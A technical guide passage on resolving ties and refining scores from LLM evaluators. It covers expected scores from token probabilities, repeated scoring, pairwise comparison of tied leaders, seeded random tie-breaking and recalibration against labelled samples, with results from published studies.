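Before building any of this, a developer should measure how much ties affect the results by using problems with known answers and always picking the worst tied answer, then always the best. In Hanna and Feng's multiple-choice test, the two results were 19 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B, but the effect can be much smaller. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) includes a similar check for a program that scores answers to questions about cause and effect. Ties for the top score were frequent because the score had only seven values. But in seven of eight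 set-ups, always taking the worst tied answer instead of the first one listed lowered the result by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Expected scores

An evaluator that prints an 8 has usually given some probability to 7 and 9 as well. The expected score averages all the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

expected score = sum over all scores s of s × p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the token for score s, divided by the total probability of all valid scores. In this made-up example, both paths print an 8:

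| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.20 |
| Second path | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7.55 |

The procedure needs no extra calls:

1. Ask for a score on a scale where each score is a single token. Some models write 10 as "1" followed by "0", so the first token can't distinguish a 10 from a 1. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.
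2. Read the token probabilities at the position of the score.
3. Discard everything that isn't a valid score, and divide the rest by their sum.
4. Compute the average and keep its decimals.

The broadest test is in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). Four evaluators judged pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of evaluator, prompt and test set. When the evaluators scored one response at a time without writing out their reasoning, using the expected score instead of the most likely one raised accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

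Almost all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those, versus 50% for a coin flip. That accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation gives 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. A longer scale was no substitute for the expected score, because GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often with 99 levels than with nine.

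Expected scores almost never tie exactly, which creates another problem. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score two attempts at speeding up a database query, repeating the scoring 100 times. One attempt was correct, and the other didn't include a check on the original database that the faster query returned the same results.

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
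|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With a coin flip for each tie, the printed scores would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times, so the expected scores were an improvement. But the expected scores put the wrong attempt first in 31 runs, which the printed scores never did. A program should therefore treat two nearly equal expected scores as a tie, and *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends a small tolerance for doing so. A developer can set the tolerance by finding, on test problems, the gap below which the higher-scoring path is right only about half the time.

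TrustJudge asks the model for a score on a 100-point scale, averages the possible scores weighted by the model's probability for each, and rescales the result to the original range. With Llama-3.1-70B as the evaluator, separate scores contradicted a direct comparison for 23.32% of pairs when the model printed scores from 1 to 5, and for 14.89% with TrustJudge. Part of that drop comes simply from having fewer ties. The study counts equal scores as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would remove half of those contradictions on average.

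To compare two answers directly, TrustJudge judges the pair in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each verdict. The share of five-answer groups with inconsistent verdicts fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Verdicts are inconsistent if, for example, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Accuracy only rose from 80.42% to 81.61%, so better consistency is weak evidence that the scores track correctness more closely.

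The method's formula takes exponentials of the probabilities themselves. If applied literally, it pulls every score toward the middle of the scale, so an evaluator that puts all its probability on 5 out of 5 ends up with a score of 3.5. Dividing the probabilities by their sum instead, as in step 3, avoids this.

Expected scores can also fail outright. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared them with printed scores and with the probability of "yes" when the evaluator has to say whether a response is good. These are average accuracies over ten collections of response pairs, with ties between printed scores broken at random:

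| Evaluator | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |

The same split appeared when the evaluators ranked 22 responses to each prompt. Llama's correlation with a reference ranking by GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 with printed scores to 0.45 with expected scores, while Qwen's fell from 0.40 to −0.15, worse than a random order. A probe trained on Qwen's hidden states reached 0.46, so the hidden states contained useful information that the score probabilities didn't reflect. Prometheus, a model trained for grading, failed completely because it didn't follow the instruction to print only a score.

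Two checks catch most such failures. The program should log the total probability of all valid scores, since a low total means the evaluator was likely to write something else. The developer should also compare expected and printed scores on the same test problems before switching.

### Reasoning before the score

Written reasoning removes much of the spread that makes expected scores useful. After writing an explanation that supports an 8, an evaluator gives nearly all the probability to 8. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before scoring, the average standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. Across the four evaluators tested by Wang, Zhang and Choi, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for expected scores, but only 1.4 points for the most likely scores.

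The average gain from leaving out the explanation is not a good reason to stop an evaluator from checking a calculation. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points, and the rest of the average gain came from three much smaller models. The explanations were also short, and many of the test questions were about chat quality or safety.

In mathematics and programming, the evidence favors letting evaluators reason before they score. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested evaluators that reason at length and then print 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The score is the probability of printing 1. At finding the first error in a mathematical solution, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason scored 75.5 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for a 72-billion-parameter model without that training. Reasoning evaluators that chose among eight paths also did better than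 trained scoring models that chose among 64 without reasoning, using a similar total amount of computation.

A developer can get both benefits by running the whole evaluation several times and averaging the scores. Each run produces different reasoning and therefore a different score, so averaging restores some of the spread.

### Repeated scoring

Scoring each path repeatedly is also the simplest option when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, because the average of many sampled scores approaches the expected score. The program has to sample at a temperature above 0, collect several scores per path, and record each one.

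Suppose A and D from the running example both got a 9, and four new calls give A the scores 9, 10, 9 and 9, and D the scores 9, 8, 9 and 8. The averages are 9.25 and 8.5, so the tie is gone. Whether the difference is real depends on how much single scores vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two averages of n scores has a standard error of

0.7 × √(2/n)

or about 0.5 for four calls and 0.35 for eight. The gap of 0.75 is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. With eight calls, two averages can differ by as little as 0.125, which is far below the noise, so repeated scoring needs a tolerance for ties just as expected scores do. The formula also assumes independent calls. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) includes the same caution, that the reduction in variance depends on how closely the calls are related. And no number of calls removes a mistake that the evaluator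 makes every time.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the benefit of scoring each response several times. They used about 1,750 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. With eight scores per response instead of one, ties fell from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. Three scores per response achieved about 70% of the gain. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because a single call returned all eight replies, with one charge for the input.

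The accuracy figures overstate the improvement because Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. If a random pick would have been right in half of the ties, the gain shrinks from 9.8 points to about 2. That is closer to the result of Kwok and colleagues, who had no ties because they used expected scores. Their accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.5% when they went from one evaluation to 16.

Scoring each response several times with a cheaper model may be a better use of money than scoring it once with an expensive one. Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight scores per response reached 84.8% accuracy at 1.3 times the cost of one round with GPT-5.4. Repetition helped even at temperature 0, raising accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, because the provider's system still didn't return identical scores every time.

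Lail and Markham also recommend adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters in the task, such as valid steps and an accurate final answer in mathematics. With one score per response, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the mathematics questions from 61.2% to 73.2% at almost no cost. But with eight scores per response, the same sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%. These results are a reason to test a change of wording on the evaluator that will use it.

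The program can save calls by rescoring only the leaders. In the running example, scoring all five paths once and then A, B and D eight more times each takes 29 calls, compared with 40 for scoring every path eight times. But C, which got an 8 the first time, is never rescored, so its score can't rise. Joint scoring in random groups rescores paths with fewer calls and also lets the evaluator compare them.

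### A second stage for tied leaders

When leaders remain tied or nearly tied, the program can spend its remaining effort on them alone:

1. Compare their final answers. If the answers are all the same, keep any of the paths and stop.
2. Otherwise, take one path for each answer and compare them in pairs, in both orders. Three different answers take six calls.
3. If no path wins clearly, prefer the answer that more of the original paths reached.
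4. If that is also a tie, pick at random, and record that the pick was random.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) describes a second stage of this kind. When the three highest-scoring paths are within 5% of each other and disagree on the answer, the evaluator compares them in pairs. For each pair, it finds the points where the two paths diverge and decides which path is right at each one. The program repeats every comparison 100 times, so three pairs take 300 calls, which is worthwhile only if close contests are rare or mistakes are serious. *V1* (2026) applies pairwise comparison to the whole ranking and gives most comparisons to paths with similar ranks.

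How the program combines the two orders matters a great deal for weak evaluators. Suppose the evaluator gives path A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. The two printed verdicts cancel out, but the average probability still favors A at 65%. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs on RewardBench with a tie option, accuracy was 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict, and 56.7% when they chose a verdict for each order and then combined the verdicts. The model had a strong position bias, but its preferences were stronger in one order than in the other, and printed verdicts discard that difference.

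With many leaders, comparing every pair gets expensive. Kwok and colleagues arrange the N candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbors, so that it appears once in first place and once in second. The program then compares every candidate with the k best from this round, for a total of

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. For 20 candidates and three leaders, that is 74 instead of 190. They used this tournament with expected scores, eight repetitions and three separate criteria to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2. Accuracy was 83.1% for a single attempt and 86.5% for the chosen one, with 92.1% possible. The full set of methods therefore achieved 38% of the possible gain over a random pick.

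Step 3 works only when a problem has one correct answer, because correct paths with different valid answers split the vote. In one set-up from *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, voting gave 17.7% accuracy, while choosing by score gave 34.1% even with every tie broken the worst way. Where voting does work, it rarely produces ties. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests answers to questions about videos, only 49 of 1,837 votes among 16 paths were tied. A program can also vote first and use scores to break ties. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a fallback that does this with a majority vote and average scores.

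Many programs keep the first tied path in the list, so any pattern in the list order biases the choice. *Mid-Harness* (2026) describes a safer rule that gives each candidate a random priority, generated from a fixed seed, and picks the tied candidate with the highest priority. This makes the picks unbiased and reproducible. Recording which picks were random also keeps people from mistaking them for judgments later, for example when they use the log to measure the evaluator's accuracy.

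### Correcting scores against a small labelled sample

All these methods make scores finer, but they can leave the whole scale too strict or too generous. That requires a comparison with known answers. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, tested a correction that works through the prompt. GPT-5-mini judged whether each step in a mathematical solution was sound, and human experts had already labelled the same steps. The procedure is:

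1. Compare the evaluator's verdicts with the experts' on a labelled sample, overall and for each type of step.
2. Continue only if the evaluator's share of "sound" verdicts differs from the experts' by more than two percentage points and more than two standard errors.
3. Add a plain summary of the error to the prompt, such as "You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%", and have the evaluator grade new steps again.
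4. Check the result on a fresh labelled sample, and go back to the old verdicts if the gap has not narrowed.

On 1,000 new steps, the gap between the two shares fell from 7.8 points to 0.9, for $0.30 in model calls on top of the labelling. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. However, 91.6% of the steps were sound, so an evaluator that approved everything would have been more accurate still. The published figures imply these counts:

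| Per 1,000 steps | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 790 | 857 |
| Sound steps rejected | 144 | 76 |
| Unsound steps caught, out of 84 | 18 | 17 |

The gain came entirely from rejecting fewer sound steps. The evaluator had lowered its threshold for approval, and it still missed four out of five mistakes. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where approving more steps doesn't by itself raise accuracy, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, a difference within the noise.

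After rereading the steps, GPT-5-mini kept nearly all of its correct detections. Switching enough "unsound" verdicts to "sound" at random, without rereading, also closes the gap, but it discards correct detections along with the false alarms.

The checks before and after the correction are necessary because it can do serious damage. On a balanced set of web-browsing tasks, GPT-5-mini's gap was only 0.4 points, and regrading would have increased it to 38.6 if step 2 had not prevented it. On a set of logic problems, regrading left the gap unchanged and slightly lowered accuracy, so step 4 restored the old verdicts. The summary goes out of date when the evaluator, the prompt or the type of problem changes.

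To choose between whole paths, Murugaboopathy and colleagues trained a small statistical model on 1,000 expert labels to estimate the probability that each step is sound. The model uses GPT-5-mini's original verdict, the step's type, length and position, and the problem's difficulty. They then ranked the paths by average probability. On 7,348 problems, the top-ranked path was correct 13.7 percentage points more often than with the raw verdicts. They credit part of this gain to continuous probabilities, which break ties that yes-or-no verdicts leave. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this model can also reorder the paths. However, it may learn from the extra information that short solutions tend to be right, and fail where they aren't.

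### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on how the program uses the scores. Requiring distinct scores is acceptable only if the program uses them just to rank paths within one set, shuffles the paths, and has a scale with at least as many values as paths. Even then, the program's picks under this rule should first beat random tie-breaking on problems with known answers.

| Use of the score | Do ties matter? | Remedy | What to log | Distinct-score instruction |
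|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one path | Only if the tied leaders have different answers | Expected score or three to eight repeated scores, then the second stage | Every raw score, the tied paths and their answers, how the tie was settled | Acceptable in a separate call for the tied leaders |
| Prune a search | Only at the cut-off | Keep all the paths tied at the cut-off, or use expected scores if that costs too much | Number of paths tied at the cut-off, which ones the program dropped | Acceptable if the program compares only paths scored together |
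| Stop at a threshold | No, the level of the score matters | Recalibrate on labelled problems | Score, threshold, versions of the evaluator and prompt | Not acceptable |
| Weight a vote | Only if the totals for two answers tie | Recalibrated scores or probabilities of correctness | Number of paths and total weight for each answer | Not acceptable |
| Select or reward training data | Yes, but equally good paths should stay tied | Check answers first, then use expected scores with a tolerance for ties | Scores before any conversion to ranks, share of tied pairs | Acceptable only for ordering responses that really differ in quality, never for deciding which are good enough |
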